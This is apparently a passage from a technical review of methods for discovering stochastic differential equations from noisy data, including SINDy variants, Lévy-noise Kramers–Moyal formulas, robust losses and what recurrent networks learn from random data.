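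The theorem says nothing about which terms survive pruning. Boninsegna and colleagues found that plain thresholding was not robust for random data. They instead remove the smallest coefficient, refit, and repeat, using cross-validation (prediction of held-out data) to decide when to stop. In their main test, a particle moved at random in a potential with two wells, whose slope is

U′(x) = −3 + 18x − 12x² + 2x³.

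The method chose the right four of 20 candidate terms, giving −2.98 + 17.84x − 11.82x² + 1.96x³. The stopping point was obvious because dropping from four terms to three raised the error score from 0.00015 to 0.9.

With another library of 20 functions that also contained the right four, the method selected seven terms, including Gaussian bumps and a squared hyperbolic tangent but not the constant. The resulting curve looked similar over the range of the data. This library nevertheless had the better condition number, about 10³ against 10⁷, so its columns were easier to tell apart overall. With 100 random libraries of 50 functions, all containing the right four, the method never found the correct equation when sampling errors were large. It succeeded more often as the errors shrank, but still failed for a handful of libraries when there were no sampling errors.

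### Better estimates for a given time step

In practice, the time step is never infinitely short. Wanner and Mezić (2023), in *On Higher Order Drift and Diffusion Estimates for Stochastic SINDy*, show that the drift regression has a bias proportional to Δ and a variance proportional to 1/T, and that for diffusion the variance is proportional to Δ/T. They then reduce the bias by using more readings for each estimate. Their second-order formula for the drift is

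(−3x(t) + 4x(t+Δ) − x(t+2Δ)) / (2Δ),

and their trapezoidal method sets the ordinary increment divided by Δ equal to the average of the drift at the two ends of the step. Both have a bias proportional to Δ². By the formulas in the paper, the leading error of the trapezoidal method is a quarter as large as that of the second-order formula, although the text puts it at an eighth.

For the process dx = −x dt + σ dW with readings every 0.1 time units, the true drift coefficient is −1. Ordinary regression gives −0.952 on average, the second-order formula −0.997 and the trapezoidal method −0.999. For a record of length T, the estimate also has a random error of about √(2/T), which is 0.14 for T = 100, almost three times the regression's bias of 0.048. The second-order and trapezoidal formulas matter only for records longer than about 850 time units, where the random error is smaller than that bias.

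Drift b can also bias the diffusion estimate by adding b²Δ to it. With b = 10, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the mean squared increment divided by Δ is 2, twice the true value of σ². Wanner and Mezić describe a correction by Ragwitz and Kantz that subtracts the estimated drift from each increment before squaring it.

The central difference helps with sensor errors but fails here. In a long record of the process above, x(t+Δ) and x(t−Δ) have the same covariance with x(t), so regressing their difference on x(t) gives a drift of zero. Wanner and Mezić explain that the sums converge to a different stochastic integral from the one needed to estimate the drift. To fix this, they multiply the equations by the library terms at t−Δ instead of t, much as the earlier reading removed errors-in-variables bias.

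### Evidence accumulation in decisions

In psychology and neuroscience, evidence-accumulation models describe a decision as a noisy variable that drifts until it reaches a threshold. The basic drift-diffusion model is

dX = A dt + σ dW,

which starts at 0 and ends in one choice at X = 1 and the other at X = −1. A stronger stimulus gives a larger drift A. Lenfesty and colleagues simulated this model and three others, with up to 10,000 trials per stimulus strength, and tested whether SINDy could recover the equations from the path of the decision variable. This is much more informative than the binary choices from which SPICE has to work.

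Single trials gave mixed results because each is too short to determine A precisely. With σ = 0.11 and A = 0.04, a decision takes about 25 time units, so by the σ/√T rule the standard error of A from one trial is 0.022, more than half of A itself. They therefore used many trials, either averaging the coefficients from separate fits or fitting one equation to all trials together. The joint fit was generally the best.

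For the drift-diffusion model, averaging the drift estimates from individual trials biases the result upward. A trial that ends at X = 1 after time T gives an estimated drift of 1/T, so quick decisions produce very large estimates, and averaging gives them as much weight as slow ones. Without smoothing, the average at A = 0.04 would be about 0.052. A joint fit divides the total distance by the total time and gives 0.040.

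Another of their models has two competing accumulators, each with a leak k and an inhibition b from the other. The difference between them, D, follows

dD = ((b − k)D + S₁ − S₂) dt + noise,

where S₁ and S₂ are the inputs. Setting b = k = 10 makes the difference accumulate evidence without any loss. If SINDy estimates b as 10.1 instead, D grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1, although the coefficient is only 1% too high. Lenfesty and colleagues found this model hard to recover, and a library with only constant terms predicted its choices best.

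Their equations describe only the drift. To compare the recovered and original models, they treated the noise as known and reused the same random numbers. They acknowledge that this would not be possible with real neural recordings.

### Noise that depends on the state

In *A Machine Learning Framework for Uncovering Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamics from Noisy Data*, Bosso, Franzese and colleagues (2026) also estimate the noise, and they need much less data than Boninsegna and colleagues. They smooth the record with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of curves, and use symbolic regression to find the drift. They then subtract the predicted drift from each raw increment and divide by √Δ. The remainder should be random with variance σ(x)², which they fit by maximum likelihood.

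The method needs less data because it assumes that noise enters through fluctuating parameters. If an oscillator's stiffness fluctuates, for example, the noise is proportional to the displacement x. The diffusion can therefore contain only terms that appear in the drift, plus a constant. In simulations of a linear oscillator with constant noise, the method found the correct form of the drift at every noise level up to 10%. It also assigned small amounts of noise to terms that had none, especially at high noise levels.

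They applied it to angle measurements of two *E. coli* bacteria in connected cavities, with only about 100 readings per series. The recovered model resembled the equation that earlier researchers had used,

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ + noise,

where φ is the difference between the bacteria's phases, Δω the difference in their natural frequencies and K the coupling strength. Bosso and colleagues also report two new findings, that the coupling itself fluctuates and that it is stronger in one direction. The fluctuating coupling needs independent confirmation, because the assumption allows few other explanations and the simulations produced false noise terms of the same kind.

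Smoothing before estimating the drift is also risky when process noise dominates. In a long record whose statistics do not change over time, a smoothed variable has zero correlation with its own derivative, so regressing the derivative on the variable gives a drift of zero, as with the central difference. A noise-driven oscillator would appear undamped for the same reason. The simulated oscillators avoid this problem because an external force or their own dynamics keep them moving.

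Generative versions of SINDy put the randomness in the equation coefficients. Voina, Brunton and Kutz (2024) explain in *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems* that HyperSINDy trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates samples from a learned distribution, to produce sets of these coefficients. Bosso and colleagues object that this gives a differential equation with random coefficients rather than a separate formula for the diffusion.

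Voina and colleagues' own method, dynamic SINDy, generates coefficients that change over time. It recovered switching and oscillating coefficients in simulated oscillators and Lorenz systems. The spread of the generated coefficients followed the true noise level well for switching coefficients but less clearly for more complicated signals. The method can also recover a missing variable. In a predator–prey model, the prey population x follows dx/dt = x(α − βy), where y is the number of predators. Using only x, Voina and colleagues fitted dx/dt = x·c(t). The fitted c(t) tracked α − βy, which gives the number of predators up to a scale and a shift. Recovery became harder with more noise.

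Because of this flexibility, a good fit is weak evidence for a predator. Any positive record x(t) satisfies dx/dt = x·c(t) exactly if c(t) equals the relative growth rate of x at each moment, whether or not a predator exists. Better evidence requires c and x together to obey a fixed equation, which Voina and colleagues checked with ordinary SINDy in this example.

### What a deterministic network learns from random data

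A deterministic network trained to minimize squared error learns the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes for a given input, because that prediction has the lowest expected squared error. Over one short step of length Δ from state x, the conditional mean is x + b(x)Δ, so an equation extracted from the network can give the correct drift b(x). The network contains no estimate of the diffusion, but an analyst can estimate it from the network's one-step prediction errors on the data.

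Over long horizons, the conditional mean can be a state the system seldom occupies. A continuous version of the one-bit unit with process noise is

dx = (x − x³) dt + 0.4 dW.

The state x spends most of its time near −1 or 1 and crosses between them roughly every 100 time units. Far enough into the future, x is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best forecast is zero. The long-run probability density is proportional to exp(−2V/σ²), where V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 is the potential. The density at zero is only about 4% of its value at ±1.

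The training horizon changes the extracted equation. A network trained on single steps has stable resting points at ±1 but never switches between them when it runs on its own predictions. A network trained to predict the state several hundred time units ahead does not reproduce the switching either. Its one stable resting point is at zero, where the true drift is unstable.

Memory complicates the picture when the readings are noisy too. Let x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + η(t), with variance 1 for x and 0.25 for the reading errors. The best predictor combines its previous prediction h with the new reading w:

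h(t+1) = 0.41h(t) + 0.49w(t).

A well-trained recurrent network would learn this rule or an equivalent one, and SINDy could recover it perfectly. But the coefficient 0.41 is the weight the network gives its old prediction when a new reading arrives, not the system's decay factor. The decay factor, 0.9, appears only as the sum of the two coefficients. When the network runs freely, h replaces w and the rule reduces to multiplying h by that sum.

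### Recurrent networks with built-in randomness

A network can represent random switching if its hidden state has process noise of its own. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, construct such networks from known stochastic equations. The n units have a low-rank weight matrix, which means that their interactions involve only k directions, with k much smaller than n. The hidden state is u = Γy + c, where y contains k latent variables, Γ is an n-by-k matrix and c is a fixed offset. If the state starts in this flat k-dimensional subspace, the dynamics and the noise keep it there. The latent drift is

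f(y) = −y + V tanh(Γy + c) + d,

where V and d contain trained weights. Apart from the −y, this is a feedforward network with one hidden layer, so the universal approximation theorem applies to it. Training compares f directly with the target drift at many points and matches the noise strength at the same time, so it needs no simulated time series.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used 64 units for a noisy van der Pol oscillator, 512 for the Lorenz system and 1,024 for the Dadras system. In each case, the trajectories projected onto the latent subspace showed the expected attractor. A network with 256 units had four resting states, and an input could move the system to a chosen one by tilting the potential. Other networks with 128 units moved through three, four or five states in a fixed order. The noise in all these networks has constant strength, because additive noise in the units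 cannot produce state-dependent noise in a flat subspace.

The cycling networks show that the state-space distance cannot identify a stochastic system, because it ignores the order of states. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues added a rotating flow to the drift, designed to leave the long-run density unchanged. The flow makes the system visit its resting states in order instead of at random, but the share of time it spends in each region stays the same. The drift regression can distinguish the two systems because it uses the direction of each increment.

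Fitting a stochastic low-rank network to recordings is harder than building one from a known equation. The recordings don't include the random noise in the network's dynamics, so training has to account for many hidden paths that could have produced the same data.

None of the studies in this section extracts an equation from the hidden state of a trained recurrent network. The studies by Ding and by Voina and colleagues obtain equations by joint training, but with feedforward autoencoders or coefficient generators. Bosso and colleagues use a recurrent network, but only to propose formulas, which they then fit to data. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues go from equations to networks.

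Their networks would still be good test cases for extraction. An analyst could calculate f(y) at any point from the weights, without simulating the noise, so the σ/√T limit would not apply. The analyst could also read the noise strength from the weights. For the 512-unit network, sparse regression would have to reduce 512 tanh functions to the seven terms of the Lorenz equations, and the analyst could check every coefficient against the equations used to build the network.

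## Heavy-tailed noise and jumps

The regressions for Gaussian noise average over many readings and assume that no single reading matters much. Under heavy-tailed noise, one extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Such noise can be measurement noise, as when a sensor occasionally records a wildly wrong value, or process noise, as when a market crash or an abrupt climate shift moves the system itself.

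### Moments and polynomial libraries

Least squares depends on averages of products of library columns. With a cubic column, these include the average of w⁶, where w = x + ε is the recorded state. As more data are added, this average converges to a finite value only if the noise has a finite sixth moment, the expected value of ε⁶. Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, has a finite kth moment only if its degrees of freedom exceed k. If the noise follows this distribution, it must therefore have more than six degrees of freedom for a cubic library and more than ten for a fifth-degree library.

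With five degrees of freedom, the noise has a finite variance, but the largest of m errors grows roughly as m^(1/5). Its sixth power therefore grows as m^(6/5), and the average of w⁶ as m^(1/5). Suppose the true rate is −x³, the analyst knows the rates exactly, and the library contains only the cubic column. The fitted coefficient is the average of −x³w³ divided by the average of w⁶. The numerator converges while the denominator keeps growing, so the coefficient shrinks towards zero and the estimate gets worse as data accumulate. The growth is slow, since a tenfold increase in the denominator takes 100,000 times as much data.

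Outliers in process noise harm this kind of fit much less than outliers in measurement error do. Take the rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + η(t), with 10,000 readings of x, which has a variance of 1. If one reading is off by 1,000, the sum of squares in the denominator rises from 10,000 to about 1,010,000, and the fitted slope falls from 0.9 to about 0.01. If a disturbance of 1,000 hits the system instead, the next states are about 1,000, 900, 810 and so on. These states follow the rule closely, so the slope stays within about 0.001 of 0.9. With a nonlinear rule, however, the library also has to be correct at those extreme states.

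### Skewed errors and estimates of the noise distribution

Measurement noise can cause trouble even when all its moments are finite. Symmetric noise in a cubic column already produces a false linear term. If the noise has mean zero but is skewed, the average of (x + ε)³ is

x³ + 3σ²x + κ,

where κ is the average of ε³. To compensate, a weak-form regression on dense data adds κ to the equation as a false constant.

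Let the true equation be dx/dt = −x³, and let the errors be exponentially distributed with standard deviation s, shifted to have mean zero. Then κ = 2s³, and the regression returns

dx/dt = −x³ + 3s²x + 2s³ = −(x − 2s)(x + s)².

The true system has one resting point, at zero. The fitted system has two, a stable one at 2s and one at −s that attracts trajectories starting below it and repels those starting above it.

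One remedy, used in *Automatic Differentiation to Simultaneously Identify Nonlinear Dynamics and Extract Noise Probability Distributions* (Kaheman, Brunton and Kutz, 2020), is to estimate the error in every reading along with the equation. As in Ding's method from the previous section, the cleaned states (the readings minus their estimated errors) have to predict one another a few steps forwards and backwards, but here the candidate equation makes the predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the error estimates and the equation's coefficients together, and thresholding removes small coefficients between rounds. The approach builds on a 2019 method by Rudy, Kutz and Brunton, which used a neural network in place of the sparse equation.

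In tests on four systems at the highest noise levels the method could handle, its coefficient vectors were off by 0.5% to 7.7%. Kaheman and colleagues estimate that the method tolerates about twice as much noise as ordinary SINDy. But the cutoff λ ranged from 0.09 to 0.3 across data sets, so an analyst who doesn't know the true equation might do worse.

The estimated errors also form a sample of the noise. In a further test on the Van der Pol oscillator, they fitted seven standard distributions to this sample and picked the closest. The method identified the correct equation and type of distribution for all five kinds of noise. The table gives the results for the first variable.

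| Noise | Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| Uniform | Width | 0.141 | 0.144 |
| Gamma | Shape | 1 | 3.27 |
| Double Weibull (two humps) | Shape | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| Rayleigh | Mean | 0.178 | 0.178 |

For the gamma noise, the method found the mean and variance almost exactly but underestimated the skewness, which for a gamma distribution is 2 divided by the square root of its shape parameter. The true skewness was 2, while the fitted skewness was 1.1 for this variable and 0.6 for the other. Skewness creates the false constant, so a fitted distribution with the correct label and variance may still fail to correct for that constant.

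These tests were also fairly mild. The paper defines the noise level as a ratio of variances, but the table's values for "10%" noise fit a ratio of standard deviations, which makes the variance ratio only about 1%. None of the five distributions used to add noise to the data has heavy tails. The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution was among the seven candidates, but no test used data with Cauchy noise.

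The optimiser could fail on large outliers because it changes each estimate by only roughly the learning rate per step. With a rate of 0.001 and 15,000 steps, an estimated error that starts at zero can reach only about 15 in one round. Smoothing the data first gives a better starting point. Kaheman and colleagues also advise trying the library with and without a constant term, because a constant makes the optimiser more likely to get stuck when the noise has outliers or a nonzero mean.

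### Lévy noise

A Lévy process has independent random increments, like Brownian motion, but it can jump. The most common model is the alpha-stable process, which is Brownian motion when α = 2. When α < 2, the probability of an increment larger than y falls as y^(−α) for large y, so the largest jumps tend to be larger when α is smaller. Only moments of order below α are then finite. For α = 1.5, for example, increments have a finite mean but infinite variance.

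Heavy-tailed noise makes the usual estimate of diffusion unreliable. That estimate adds the squared increments and divides by the length T of the record. For noise with tail index α = 1.5, the largest jump in the record grows as T^(2/3) and its square as T^(4/3), so the estimate grows as T^(1/3). A record 1,000 times longer typically gives an estimate ten times larger, and faster sampling doesn't help.

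A constant drift can still be estimated, but the error shrinks only as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold requires a record 1,000 times as long instead of 100 times. For α of 1 or less, the mean increment doesn't exist and a longer record doesn't reduce the error.

Li and Duan (2020), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Discovering Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Lévy Noise*, solve both problems by treating large and small increments separately. Their model is

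dx = b(x) dt + Λ(x) dB + σ dL,

where B is Brownian motion, L is a symmetric Lévy process and σ is constant. The drift is b(x) and the diffusion is a(x) = Λ(x)². The data are M pairs of states separated by a short time h. During that time, Brownian motion moves the state by an amount of order √h, so an increment much larger than √h is almost certainly a jump. The analyst chooses a threshold ε well above √h and proceeds as follows:

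1. Count the increments with sizes from ε to 5ε, from 5ε to 25ε and from 25ε to 125ε. For an alpha-stable process, each count should be smaller than the one before by a factor of 5^α. With counts n₀ and n₁ in the first two ranges, α = ln(n₀/n₁)/ln 5. The third range gives another estimate, and the method averages the two.
2. Calculate σ from the counts, now that α is known.
3. Discard all increments larger than ε. Regress the remaining increments, divided by h and multiplied by the fraction kept, on the function library to get the drift. The small jumps are symmetric, so they cancel on average.
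4. Regress the squares of the remaining increments in the same way, after subtracting the contribution of small jumps, to get the diffusion. For one variable, the amount to subtract is 2cσ^α ε^(2−α)/(2−α), where c is a known constant that depends on α.

The formulas used in these steps generalise the Kramers–Moyal formulas, which express drift and diffusion as averages of increments and squared increments. Li and Duan later called the generalised versions nonlocal Kramers–Moyal formulas, because a jump connects states that are far apart.

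### Tests on simulated jumps

The first test was a system with two wells,

dx = (4x − x³) dt + (1 + x) dB + 2 dL.

Li and Duan set ε = 1 and simulated a single step of 0.001 from each of 10 million starting points between −3 and 3. In all three cases, the regressions selected exactly the right terms from polynomials up to sixth degree.

| True α | Estimated α | σ (true 2) | x in drift (true 4) | x³ in drift (true −1) | Constant in diffusion (true 1) |
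|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 2.004 | 3.967 | −0.993 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 2.007 | 3.997 | −0.997 | 0.990 |
| 1.5 | 1.499 | 2.020 | 4.061 | −1.009 | 0.907 |

The method needs a lot of data because only the jumps carry information about α. For α = 1.5, the formulas predict about 10,300 increments in the first range, 920 in the second and 82 in the third. Together these are about 0.1% of the data.

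The diffusion is the hardest part to estimate at α = 1.5, because the correction for small jumps is 3.39 while the true diffusion at x = 0 is 1. An error of 1% in the correction therefore changes the diffusion estimate there by more than 3%. A smaller ε would reduce the correction, but Brownian motion would then add to the jump counts. At ε = 0.1, the estimates of α for the three cases were 2.38, 2.15 and 2.23, all above the largest possible value. At ε = 0.5, they were 0.50, 1.01 and 1.52.

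A test on a noisy Lorenz system shows how pruning can hide a bias. At α = 0.5, the estimated diffusion of the first variable contained three false terms,

0.0998x₁² − 0.1996x₁x₂ + 0.0996x₂².

These terms are almost exactly h times the square of the drift 10(x₂ − x₁), which is the finite-step bias known from Gaussian noise. At α = 1, the pruning deleted them, but the constant rose from its true value of 2 to 2.26. This increase is close to 0.27, the average of 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² over the starting points, so the pruning had moved the bias into the constant and made the equation shorter but no more accurate.

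Another test used a gene-regulation model whose equation contains fractions, and the library didn't include the true terms. The fitted curves matched the true ones over the range of the data, but their coefficients were as large as −230 and 130 and mostly cancelled. Such a formula is useful for simulation but doesn't explain the system.

All these data were free of measurement error. A single bad reading looks like a jump followed by an equal jump back. If one reading in 1,000 had an error larger than ε, the 10 million readings of a continuous record would contain about 20,000 false jumps, compared with about 11,300 real ones at α = 1.5. As with Gaussian noise, pairs of opposite increments reveal such errors, so an analyst can check for these pairs before counting jumps.

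### Noise that depends on the state

In many systems, the strength of the jumps depends on the state. *Nonlocal Kramers-Moyal formulas and data-driven discovery of stochastic dynamical systems* (Li and Duan, 2026) extends the method to this case and to jumps that favour one direction. The extended method divides the range of each variable into bins and counts upward and downward jumps separately in each bin. The totals over all bins give α and the skewness, and the count within a bin gives the noise strength σ there. A regression on the σ values then gives a formula for σ(x).

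Skewed jumps no longer cancel in the drift regression, so the drift needs a correction too. This correction contains the factor 1/(1 − α), and the one for the diffusion contains 1/(2 − α), so small errors in the noise estimates become large when α is near 1 or 2. The method also fails near α = 0. With 10 million data points, Li and Duan found the errors acceptable if α was at least 0.05 away from 0, 1 and 2. They recommend an ε between 10 and 50 times √h.

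They also prove that the errors in α, the skewness and σ(x) are of order

h + 1/N + √(N/(Mh)),

where N is the number of bins. More bins describe σ(x) in finer detail but leave fewer jumps in each one. The product Mh is the total time observed, so sampling the same period more often reduces only the first term. A separate theorem shows that the drift and diffusion estimates converge to the best approximation the library allows, but it assumes that the jump law is already known exactly.

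The larger of two tests used a network of five noisy Rössler oscillators, with 15 variables, 20 million data points and a library of 136 terms. All estimates of α were within 0.06 of the true values, and the drift equations contained the right terms. The least accurate drift estimates were for a constant with a true value of 0.2, which was estimated at between 0.21 and 0.27. For one variable in each oscillator, the true noise strength was 1 + sin²x, which the polynomial library could only approximate. Li and Duan attribute errors in that variable's estimated diffusion to this approximation. The constant term in the estimated diffusion was between 0.79 and 0.93 instead of 1.

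The 15-variable test needed only twice as much data as the two-variable test, because they assumed that each variable's noise strength depends on that variable alone. Without this assumption, they would need bins covering all 15 dimensions, and the data required would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The printed diffusion correction includes the skewness as a factor, which does not follow from the paper's theorem. Since symmetric jumps have zero skewness, the printed formula would remove the correction for them. The published estimates for variables with symmetric jumps are close to the true values, so the calculations probably used the correct formula.

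### Exact recovery from corrupted data

Sometimes most readings are perfect and a few are completely wrong, for example because a recording device fails for a while. Tran and Ward (2016), in *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, prove that the exact equation can be recovered in such a case. They write

Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ + E,

where each row of E contains the errors at one moment, and most rows are zero. Instead of minimising the sum of squared errors, they minimise the sum of the lengths of the rows, ‖E₁‖ + ‖E₂‖ + …

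Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The equations are polynomials, and the library contains all their terms.
- The wrong rows are a limited share of the data, and their errors are bounded.
- All other states and rates of change are exact.
- There are enough measurements, and the trajectory's time averages follow a strong form of the central limit theorem, as mathematicians have proved for the chaotic Lorenz system.

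Under these conditions, the minimisation returns the true coefficients with high probability. The proof rests on a condition for a single equation. No library column may be a combination of the others, and for every combination v of columns and every set S of s rows,

Σ_(i in S) |vᵢ| < ½ Σ_(all i) |vᵢ|.

This condition is necessary and sufficient for recovery from every pattern of s wrong rows. If the library contains only the constant 1, the condition requires fewer than half the rows to be wrong, and the estimate is the median of the rates. For rates of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 100, the median is 2 and the mean is 21.6. In larger libraries, the chaotic motion helps by spreading each combination of terms over many rows.

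The limit on the size of the errors matters because a wrong reading also enters the library. Suppose 10,000 readings have an average |x|³ of 1. One wrong reading of 22 adds 10,648 to the cubic column, more than all the others together, so the condition fails. Heavy-tailed noise violates the assumptions because it affects every reading and has no upper bound.

### Robust losses

A robust loss limits the influence of large errors without assuming that the other readings are exact. Examples include the absolute error and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. To see the difference from Tran and Ward's theorem, suppose 10,000 exact pairs of states follow x → 0.9x, with a standard deviation of 1, and an error of 1,000 is added to one starting state. Least squares gives a slope of about 0.01, while minimising the absolute errors gives exactly 0.9. If every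 next state also contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.44, the absolute loss gives about 0.85, which is no longer exact but still far better than least squares.

Robust losses limit the effect of a large error in the rate or next state, but a large false state can still dominate a library column. In the noise-free example, an error above about 8,000 would outweigh all the other states combined and pull the slope almost to zero. Trimming avoids this by removing whole rows. *A unified sparse optimization framework to learn parsimonious physics-informed models from data* (2019) adds trimming to SINDy by giving each row a weight between 0 and 1 and fitting the weights together with the coefficients. The analyst must choose in advance how many rows to remove. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) describes a trade-off between finding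 corrupted rows and finding a sparse equation. One reason is that a row may fit badly either because the reading is wrong or because the equation lacks a term.

Trimming can also remove real events. If x decays as dx/dt = −x but jumps up by 5 about once every ten time units, its average rate of change is −x + 0.5. A trimmed regression that discards the jumps returns −x, which correctly describes the motion between jumps but predicts that x settles at zero, when its long-run average is 0.5. The nonlocal Kramers–Moyal method also excludes the jumps when estimating the drift, but it keeps their statistics in the model.

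### What a network would learn

These methods all fit equations to raw data rather than starting from a trained recurrent or state-space network, and their published tests mostly use simulations. The training loss largely determines what a network would learn from heavy-tailed data.

A network trained on squared error estimates the conditional mean. With alpha-stable process noise and α between 1 and 2, this mean exists, but the expected loss is infinite and a few jumps dominate the gradients. When α is 1 or less, the mean does not exist. A network trained on absolute error estimates the conditional median, which always exists. If the noise is symmetric, the median after a short step h from state x is approximately x + b(x)h, where b is the drift, so an equation extracted from the network could give the correct drift even at α = 0.5.

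With skewed jumps, the two losses lead to different equations. In the example with upward jumps of 5, a network trained on single short steps would learn −x + 0.5 from squared error and −x from absolute error. Both could be faithful extractions, so an analyst needs to know the loss to interpret the constant. Gradient clipping, a common way to stabilise the training of recurrent networks, limits how much a batch with a large jump can change the weights. A network trained on squared error with clipping may therefore learn something between the mean and the median.

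The hidden state of a tanh network or a standard GRU stays between −1 and 1, so all its moments are finite and a polynomial library of hidden states has no infinite averages. But these networks saturate. A tanh unit with an input weight of 1 and no other input gives the same output, to eight decimals, for readings of 10 and 1,000, so it can't represent how the system returns from such different states. A linear state-space layer doesn't saturate, but its state has heavy tails when its input does. Hidden states copied from the network contain no measurement error, so large values don't bias a fit with the right library, although they can make it numerically unstable.

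A deterministic network contains no jump law, but an analyst could estimate one from the network's one-step prediction errors on the data. Counting the large errors in successive ranges, as in the first step of Li and Duan's method, would give α and σ. This approach would require clean measurements and a network that predicts the drift well. The analyst should first test it on a simulated system with a known α.
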